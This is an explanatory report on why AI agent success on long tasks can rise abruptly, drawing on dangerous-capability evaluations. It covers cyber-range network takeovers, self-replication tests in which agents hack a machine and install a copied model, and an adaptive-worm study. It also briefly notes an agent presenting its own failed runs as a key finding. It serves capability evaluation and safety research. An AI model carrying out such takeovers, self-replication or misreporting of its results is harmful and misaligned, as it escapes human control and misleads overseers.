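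*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated web services, on jobs such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request. The models did the jobs individually and in chains of up to 20, with five runs of each task. Multiplying the success rates for the individual jobs predicted 84.4% success on two-job chains, and the observed rate was 84.3%. On 20-job chains it predicted 41%, but the agents succeeded 74% of the time. These figures exclude two groups of chains with many tasks that no model completed.

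Part of the gap comes from the grading. The grader checked only the final job and the earlier jobs that later ones depended on, and successful agents typically needed 14 tool calls for a nominal 20 jobs. So the chains had fewer essential steps than their length suggests. Wan and colleagues also think that agents that handle the early jobs in a simulated service tend to handle the later ones. In 77% of failed runs, the agent put the service in the correct final state but then returned an answer that the grader rejected. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the nine simulated services. This looks more like a task with one hard step than a chain of equally hard ones, though a strict answer format may be part of what makes that step hard.

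Even in a repetitive task, different skills can fail at different rates. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row. For each record, the model had to update a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it never got the counter wrong. Its error rate on copying and adding stayed near 0.4% per step. Its error rate on recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2% in the first half of the records to 1.1% in the second.

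The error rate rose because the later steps were harder. Some codes in the second half repeated ones from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could not happen near the start, and the model missed more of these. It also began to report new codes as repeats. When a repeat came only 5 or 40 records after the original, the model did no worse late in the run than early on, so the rise doesn't mean that the model got worse as the run went on. A single error rate for the whole task would have hidden which steps were harder.

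### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed their experiment to remove planning and knowledge from the task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

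Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. This could have been because the transcript was getting longer or because it contained the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the transcript so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free transcript, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy dropped in models of every size. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for this tendency of models to make more mistakes when their earlier ones are in the transcript.

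Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness on harder problems. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, performance fell by 10–20% when a model was shown failed attempts at a problem, and telling it that the attempts were wrong didn't fully remove the effect. Reasoning may protect a model from a wrong running total more easily than from a plausible but mistaken approach.

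Self-conditioning doesn't affect the formula if the first error always ruins the run, because later errors can't change the outcome. It can make the rise in success sharper on tasks where an agent can survive a slip. Suppose that a run fails only when a slip leads to a second error, and that both kinds of error become rarer by the same factor. The expected number of fatal combinations then falls with the square of the error rate, so success would go from 10% to 90% with a 4.7-fold fall in errors instead of a 22-fold one.

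### Errors that agents repair

Agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop software. Language models marked the errors and three researchers checked them. Of 1,403 errors, the agents repaired 725 without help, usually within two or three steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of the successful runs it examined. The assumption that every error is fatal is therefore wrong for these tasks, and the error rate in the formula should count only errors that the agent fails to repair.

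An uncorrected error can make a run fail long after the error occurs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch such errors in time.

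Better repair can make success rise faster, because it multiplies the benefit of making fewer errors. On the desktop tasks studied by Duan and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 1.9 errors per run and repaired 46% of them. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.0 and repaired 66%. Errors roughly halved, but unrepaired errors fell by two thirds, from about 1.05 per run to 0.35. Measuring only how often agents make errors would therefore have understated the improvement.

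Success on long tasks may not keep rising this sharply. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at correcting without outside feedback. If so, success would rise more slowly than one would expect from the drop in errors.

Repairing some errors does not help much if others remain. In the runs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents that repaired every error completed the task 60% of the time. Those that repaired only some completed it 18% of the time, and those that repaired none completed it 21% of the time. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since errors are probably easier to repair on easier tasks.

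## What does partial credit reveal, and where does it mislead?

An agent can fix many of its errors, complete most of a task and still fail. Partial credit, a score that rises with how much of the task an agent completes or how well it does so, distinguishes that agent from one that made no progress. It is most useful when agents almost never complete a task, because counting only full successes then shows little about how close they came.

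### Four ways to estimate a rate near zero

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, when they tested models for skills such as hacking, deception and self-proliferation. They wanted to estimate how likely an agent was to complete a dangerous task even if it had never done so. They used four methods, moving to the next whenever one gave no estimate.

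The first method was to run agents end to end and count the successes. This is simple and unbiased, but it takes an average of 10,000 runs to see one success from an agent with a success rate of 1 in 10,000.

If no run succeeded, they divided the task into milestones that the agent had to complete in a fixed order. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiplied the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task.

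If the agent never passed a given milestone, a human expert helped it through a method called expert best-of-N. At each turn the agent wrote N possible next actions, and the testers sorted them by the probability the model gave each. The expert chose the first one that seemed likely to make progress. Choosing the action in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and each bit halved the estimated chance of success. For example, if the expert chose the first action, then the third, then the first again, the help came to 5.6 bits and the estimate was 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

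As a last resort, they calculated the probability that the model would reproduce a human-written solution exactly. This gives a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the task, but the bound may be many orders of magnitude too low because the model could solve the task in countless other ways.

### Why milestones give steadier estimates

Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each one time in 20, so it completes the task one time in 400. In 100 end-to-end runs, about 95 would stop at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. The chance of seeing no complete success is 78%.

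A tester could instead make 100 attempts at each milestone for roughly the same total cost, since each attempt covers only part of the task, and expect about five successes at each. The product of the two measured rates has a typical error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the end-to-end estimate. Its variance (the square of that error) is about 9.5 times lower.

Milestones can also show progress sooner. If the agent's success rate at each milestone doubled from 5% to 10%, its end-to-end rate would rise from 0.25% to 1%, and a tester with 100 end-to-end runs would still have a 37% chance of seeing no success. At each milestone, successes would rise from about five in 100 attempts to about ten.

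*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task in this way never increases the variance if every success must pass through every milestone. The proof leaves out some small terms, but the result still holds when they are included. It is harder to establish whether real tasks meet the milestone condition.

### Ten tasks with measurable success rates

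Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the estimates to be checked. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The tasks involved editing programs, analysing a spreadsheet or solving puzzles, and each had two to eight milestones. The researchers ran each task end to end 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting the later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts at the earlier ones.

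They then graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. Under strict grading, an agent had to submit the right value for every milestone in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. Here are the results for five of the tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
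| Freon volume calculation | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 77% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 25% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates fitted the strict grades well. On nine of the ten tasks, the measured rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. The exception was a program-editing task that the agent completed once in 100 runs, although the estimate was 0.1%. Only seven of the 100 attempts at the task's first milestone succeeded, all with poor solutions that later attempts had to build on. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution raised the estimate about fortyfold, to 4.3%.

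Under outcome grading, the measured rate was above the estimate on all ten tasks, and above the confidence interval on seven. On two of those seven, it was above the interval by about two percentage points or less, which could be chance, since 100 runs also measure the true rate imprecisely. But chance can't explain a gap of 40 points on the scavenger hunt or 35 on the freon calculation.

The estimates were too low because a list of milestones describes one route to the goal, and agents found others. In a problem about a marathon runner, the researchers expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. In another task, a later step had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. Sometimes an agent passed a milestone but did not submit the result.

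Some milestones can also be completed in a different order. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to sign up for an online data service and then install web software, although it could have done these in either order. Their Bitcoin wallet task suits the method better, because an agent has to download the software before creating a wallet, and create the wallet before generating an address.

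Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a strong natural order, so they expect larger errors on more open-ended work, such as debugging a large program. Such errors would make testers believe that an agent was further from succeeding than it was, which is more dangerous in a safety test than believing it was closer.

### Why expert help doesn't convert into a success rate

The expert best-of-N estimates were much worse. In the doubling task, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and continues for eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. This is because choosing even the first action on the list counts as one bit, so eight correct first choices give an estimate of 1/2⁸.

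Changing the formula wouldn't fully solve this problem, because any formula that converts bits of help into a success rate gives the same rate to two tasks that need the same number of bits. An easy task can need as many bits as a hard one if it includes enough trivial steps, such as printing a greeting. Each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success, so an agent would still complete the easy task far more often.

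Højmark and colleagues trace the error to importance sampling, a statistical method in which a tester makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The right correction is the chance that the agent would have taken an action alone, divided by the chance that it took that action with the expert's help. This ratio is close to one if nearly every action on the list would make progress, but the formula never gives more than one half. Bits of help might still show whether a new model needs less assistance than the last one on the same task, provided the same expert judges both.

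### How much risk do repeated failures rule out?

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent fails every attempt at every milestone, how reassuring this is depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Suppose an agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones. If its true success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, it would still fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, so at 97.5% confidence the tester can't rule that rate out. What it implies for the whole task depends on the consequences of failure:

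- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass four milestones in a row, which has a chance of 0.006%. It could make at least 169 attempts at individual milestones before its chance of completing the task exceeded 1%.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total. It could make just ten attempts before its chance exceeded 1%.

An intruder that gets locked out after one mistake is closer to the first case, and one that keeps control of each machine it captures is closer to the second. The same test results therefore support very different claims about safety in the two cases.

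Both figures are based on the assumption that the agent can't bypass the milestones, but in Højmark and colleagues' tasks it often could. A second assumption is that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that testing milestones separately can't show whether this is true.

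One of their examples shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose an agent understands the target system in one campaign out of ten. When it does, it always passes both milestones, and otherwise it passes neither. Tests that start afresh at each milestone would find a 10% success rate at both, and multiplying these would give 1%, but the agent would complete the task in 10% of campaigns.

### Steps reached and attacks completed

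Partial credit and full success can behave differently on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In The Last Ones, a range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent has to complete a 32-step takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks on this range. Over ten runs each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times. The average number of steps was 38% higher for the newer model, while the end-to-end success rate rose from zero to 30%.

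The step count was a useful warning here, because completions alone would not have distinguished Opus 4.6, which typically got halfway, from a model that stopped at the first machine. But Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps can mislead, because a typical run may not have stopped near step 22. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven unfinished runs averaged only about 18.

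Under the formula for a chain of equal steps, an agent averaging 16 steps would finish 22% of the time, and one averaging 22 steps would finish 46%. Both models finished less often, which may mean that the later steps are harder than the early ones, though ten runs per model are too few to reject the formula. If the later steps are harder, average steps would make both models look closer to a complete attack than they were.

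AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview the following month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps. The gap in completions may be due to chance, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

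A record of steps can also show why a model scored zero. In April, Mythos Preview failed every attempt at Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so the zero was almost no evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

### When partial credit rises and success doesn't

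Partial credit can also make an agent seem closer to success than it is. Suppose an agent moving the online shop can never connect the payment service, the seventh of the ten steps. If its reliability on each of the first six steps improves from 85% to 99.9%, the average share of steps completed rises from 35% to 60%, but its chance of moving the shop remains zero. Nothing in the record shows that the agent is learning to connect payments, yet someone who extrapolated the average might expect success within another generation or two.

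Something similar happened on The Last Ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared downloadable models with models that their developers keep private. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A tester who had scored only the first third of the range would have rated the two models about equal.

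AISI notes that a step count can't explain such a stall. The model may lack the technical skill for one step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. More training on that technique might quickly fix a missing skill, but an inability to sustain plans would probably affect every long task. Testers could distinguish the two by starting the model at step 12 and seeing how far it gets.

Progress on one range also doesn't reliably predict success on a harder one. In the same July comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. AISI later tested it on Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, succeeded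 in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Those outcomes alone can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was one step or twenty from success. But scoring agents against a fixed list of steps would work badly for Zero Energy, because the agents had to find their own way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the range's router settings that let an agent reach protected machines without first taking over the outer ones. If testers had made "take over an outer machine" the first milestone, an agent that used this shortcut would have missed that milestone and still reached the goal.

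### High grades for work that nobody would accept

Office tasks don't end with a password to capture, so testers often grade them with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good result should meet. The research group Epoch AI wrote rubrics for tasks from its staff's work, based on the standards it applies to employees. In its October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

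The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the group's November tests of newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose 17 points in a month while the number of acceptable results stayed at zero.

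A model can have a high average score without passing any task. If a model met each criterion 82% of the time and its errors were independent, it would meet every criterion on 14% of ten-item rubrics and 2% of twenty-item ones. The errors probably aren't independent, because some criteria are harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, so the models may have earned many of their points on the easier criteria.

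One mistake can also spoil otherwise good work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader using a rubric might deduct a few points for the token limit and a few more for the conclusion, but anyone who relied on the report would have been misled about its main result.

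Still, the count of zero passes makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Hong and colleagues expect models to become good enough at more tasks for staff to hand them over. In each case, the model's work would improve gradually until staff suddenly stopped correcting it and let the model do the task.

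### Weights, fatal errors and alternative routes

A checklist score depends on the weight given to each item. Suppose a person moving the online shop needs ten minutes for each of the first six steps, two hours to connect the payment service, and 20 minutes for each of the last three steps. An agent that always stops at the payment step completes 60% of the steps but only 25% of the work, measured by human time. The lower figure better reflects how much work is left, although human time is an imperfect guide to what is hard for an agent.

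Giving serious errors more weight doesn't solve the problem of fatal errors, because a legal brief that cites an invented court case can offset any deduction with points earned elsewhere. Some tests therefore give zero to any result with a serious error. One example is Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work whose main pass-rate measure gives zero to a submission with a material factual error, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

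Reducing the whole score to zero when an agent fails any essential item brings back some of the steepness that partial credit removes. The table shows the average score on a ten-item checklist if every item has the same chance of success and errors are independent. In the middle column, three of the items are essential.

| Chance of meeting each item | Share of items met | Score with three essential items | All ten items met |
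|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 68% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 83% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

As reliability rises from 80% to 95%, the plain share of items rises by 15 points, the score with essential items by 39 and all-or-nothing success by 49. The score with essential items is more useful than the plain share to a client who would reject a brief with an invented citation. But a jump in that score is weaker evidence that the model changed abruptly.

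OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 include both partial-credit scores and pass rates. IBTimes UK reports that Astra was 5.5 percentage points ahead on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. On Harvey LAB-AA, Astra passed at more than twice Fable's rate. The tests cover different work, so the scoring may explain only part of the difference between these leads. The choice of tasks and criteria also matters, since Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra on Epoch's rubrics.

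Testers can give credit for different routes by replacing the list of steps with a tree. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated cyberattacks, uses attack trees that record which conditions an agent must meet before each action, so an agent can earn credit for any route that meets them. A tree would fix the ordering problem in Phuong and colleagues' web task, but an agent would still get no credit for a route that the designers never imagined, such as the one through the misconfigured router.

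Irregular also finds that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to combine them, follow a branching plan or recover from their own errors. This suggests that tests of separate tasks overestimate risk, since an agent that can do each part of an attack but not the whole is less capable than its scores imply. Irregular, however, concludes that such tests underestimate risk.

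Every form of partial credit also needs a grader that can recognise partial success. An automatic grader can check intermediate results if the agent has to submit them in a set format, but the instructions then reveal some of the steps. That makes the task easier when the main difficulty is deciding what to do, as in designing an experiment. Another language model can grade free-form work, but it may be judging answers to problems it can't reliably solve itself. Epoch's staff graded the November results by hand, which avoids this weakness but takes far more labour than automatic grading.

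## How suddenly did self-replication success rise?

Successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus went from completing a self-replication test in 6% of runs to 81% in nine months. OpenAI's GPT-5 series went from 0% to 33% on the same test in seven months. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the test and published how many runs reached each milestone. Those counts make it possible to separate the effect of all-or-nothing scoring from changes in the agents.

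### One easy target, eight milestones

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent starts on one machine and has to break into a second machine on an isolated network, then set up a working copy of a language model there. Four of the eight milestones cover the break-in, ending with full control of the target. The other four cover replication: finding the model's files, copying its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), starting the copy, and getting an answer from it, which makes the run a success.

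Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so agents based on them can't reach their own weights. In this test, they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a downloadable model of about 119 gigabytes. The results measure how well these agents can install another model on a machine they have hacked. To replicate itself, such an agent would first have to copy its own weights off its developer's servers.

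The 81% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 would succeed against a real company, because the researchers built the target with a single weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have. They also gave the target machine suitable processors and told the agent to attack it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable.

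The test is better suited to comparing models. All six Claude and GPT models had the same target and harness, so a change of harness can't explain the rise. The test also used only one task, so averaging over easy and hard tasks didn't make the curve less steep.

### Where the runs failed

The table excludes runs in which a model refused the task. The percentages for copying, starting and answering are the share of runs that succeeded among those that passed the previous milestone. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty for rates based on few runs.

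| Model and release | Found the files | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Got an answer | Whole task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 97% | 23% (8/35) | 50% (4/8) | 50% (2/4) | 6% (2/36) | 1.5–18% |
| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 100% | 86% (32/37) | 81% (26/32) | 23% (6/26) | 16% (6/37) | 8–31% |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 97% | 100% (35/35) | 97% (34/35) | 85% (29/34) | 81% (29/36) | 65–90% |
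| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 89% | 48% (20/42) | 0% (0/20) | no runs | 0% (0/47) | 0–7.6% |
| GPT-5.1, Nov 2025 | 92% | 28% (22/78) | 5% (1/22) | 0% (0/1) | 0% (0/85) | 0–4.3% |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 2026 | 94% | 85% (29/34) | 41% (12/29) | 100% (12/12) | 33% (12/36) | 20–50% |

All six models, including the oldest, gained full control of the target in at least 91% of their runs, and Opus 4 did so in all 36. Better hacking could therefore hardly have raised the score on this target. Nearly all of the improvement came from copying the weights, starting the copy and getting it to answer, which are closer to a system administrator's job than to a hacker's. Palisade's researchers, however, say that the jump closely tracks improvements in autonomous hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

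Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 copied them in 86% of the runs that reached that step and usually started the copied model, but it seldom got an answer from it. Opus 4.6 got an answer 85% of the time. The success rate for this final step appears to have fallen from 50% for Opus 4 to 23% for Opus 4.5, but only four Opus 4 runs reached it, so the fall may be due to chance.

The GPT models also got worse at one step, copying the weights, before they got better. GPT-5 succeeded in 48% of the runs that had found the files, and GPT-5.1 in 28%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. The whole-task score did not show this decline because it was zero for both models.

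GPT-5.4 then improved at two steps, copying the weights and launching the copy, and it needed both improvements to complete the task in 33% of runs. If it had copied the weights as rarely as GPT-5.1, it would have completed the task in 11% of runs. If it had launched the copy as rarely as GPT-5.1, it would have completed the task in 4%. The study did not test the versions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so these improvements may have arrived in separate releases.

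Air and colleagues also tested downloadable models, some of which struggled to break in. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained full control of the target in 36% of runs, while its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did so in 81%. The milestones show a clear improvement, but the whole-task results, 0 out of 25 and 4 out of 31, are too close to rule out chance.

Two models can also reach the same score by failing at different stages. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each completed the task in 33% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B broke in on only 58% of runs, but it copied the weights in 27 of the 28 runs in which it gained control.

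The Qwen models used a different harness, in which the agent that broke in had to hand the replication over to a second agent. Air and colleagues say that runs that failed after this handover usually did so because the agent filled its context window or a file transfer timed out. They do not count these failures as limits of the model's ability. A better harness might therefore raise the Qwen scores suddenly without any change in the models.

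### The same runs with a different finish line

We can rescore these runs as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored arithmetic answers. The next table compares the whole-task score with the average share of the eight milestones reached, and with the score each model would have received if a run counted as a success once the agent had started the copy.

| Model | Whole task | Share of milestones | Success if starting the copy were enough |
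|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| Opus 4.5 | 16% | 84% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 61% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 79% | 33% |

If the task had ended one milestone earlier, the Opus jump would have come with Opus 4.5, where success would have risen from 11% to 70%, and Opus 4.6 would have looked like a modest improvement. The GPT jump would have stayed where it was, because every GPT-5.4 run that started the copy also got an answer.

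The share of milestones reached rises more gently. It grew by 17 points from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, then by 11 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.5 already reached 84% of the milestones, which left room for a gain of at most 16 points. Counting missed milestones avoids this ceiling. The average run missed 2.6 of the eight with Opus 4, 1.3 with Opus 4.5 and 0.4 with Opus 4.6. Misses halved in the first six months and fell by two thirds in the next three, so progress did speed up, even though partial credit removes the leap from the Opus scores.

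### Was this faster than agents in general?

To compare the rise with other trends, we can convert the Opus success rates to cumulative hazard, the expected number of fatal errors in a run. The cumulative hazard was about 2.9 for Opus 4, 1.8 for Opus 4.5 and 0.2 for Opus 4.6. It is the sum of the hazards of the separate steps, so we can also see which steps caused most of each model's failures. Copying the weights accounted for 1.5 of Opus 4's 2.9, and getting an answer accounted for 1.5 of Opus 4.5's 1.8.

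The hazard halved about 3.7 times in nine months. About three of those halvings came in the last three months, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Opus 4 succeeded in only 2 of 36 runs, so its hazard could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.2. Over the whole nine months, the approximate 95% interval for the number of times the hazard halved is 2.5 to 5. For the first six months, the interval is slightly below zero to 1.6, so the whole-task results can't establish that Opus 4.5 was better than Opus 4. For the last three months, it is 1.9 to 4.3, which leaves little doubt that Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5.

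Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If an agent's error rate is constant throughout a task, each doubling halves that rate, so it would halve 2.25 times in nine months. Starting from Opus 4's 6%, success would have risen to 36% after six months and 54% after nine. Opus actually scored 16% in November, below the trend, and 81% in February, above it.

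Self-replication success rose faster than would have been expected from progress in cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which it regards as an upper bound on the doubling time. At that pace, self-replication success would have reached only 27% after nine months.

The time horizons of the same two models allow a more direct comparison. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Under a steady error rate, that growth would have raised success on Palisade's test from 16% to 47%. On the steeper curve that Zhao estimated for a typical task, success would have reached about 61%.

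Both predictions fall short of 81%, but the time horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the error rate were steady, the two ends of that interval would predict success rates of 18% and 87%. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's suite has few very long tasks and the best models had nearly reached its limits. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

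Anthropic's models were improving faster overall by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that their benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic released both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after that date. If error rates sped up similarly, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and the error rate would have halved about 1.5 times in the last three months. That is half as many halvings as Palisade's test recorded, and slightly below the bottom of the interval.

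### Component tests rose earlier and more slowly

The AI Security Institute measured replication skills separately. Its trends report covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Each model had ten runs at each task. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in under 5% of runs, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

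If all 11 tasks were equally hard, this rise would require the hazard to fall about sixfold, or a little over 2.5 halvings in roughly two and a half years. The tasks probably vary in difficulty, which makes the average success rate rise more slowly, so the sixfold estimate may understate how fast models improved at each skill. It still suggests gradual improvement, with no jump close to the size of the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

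The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Opus 4 and GPT-5 came out in May and August 2025, around when the institute's best scores passed 60%, yet they completed 6% and 0% of runs on Palisade's test. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time if failures were independent. The institute found that models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. Installation was also where Opus 4 and GPT-5 failed in Palisade's test.

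The component scores gave earlier warning but could not show when an agent would manage the whole sequence. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, because the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a model would have to complete several of those actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

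The jump can appear earlier when the model is easier to install. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, a model about a quarter the size of the one in Palisade's test, replicated itself in 70% of runs. Pan's team gave the agent access to the target from the start, but Opus 4 broke in every time and still did much worse, so the difference must come from the later steps. The smaller model may have been easier to copy and start, or the harness may have suited the task better. A tester who had tracked agents on Pan's task would have dated self-replication to well before Opus 4.6.

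*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, treats Pan's result as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Neither study tested a realistic sequence of obstacles, such as acquiring resources while evading detection, and the review describes the gap between component tasks and real replication as substantial.

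### Later tests with smaller models

Two later studies used models small enough to run on modest hardware. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, reported 15 trials of an agent on an isolated network of 33 machines. In seven days, the agent took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them. (The paper says that the agent exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches its share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the agent identified.)

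Once this agent controlled a machine, it copied itself there about 88% of the time. Breaking in was harder than copying, the reverse of the pattern for Opus 4 and GPT-5. Copying was less demanding than in Palisade's test because a copy on a weak machine could use a language model running elsewhere on the network. The agent also had a week to spread, so its rates are not comparable with success rates for single runs.

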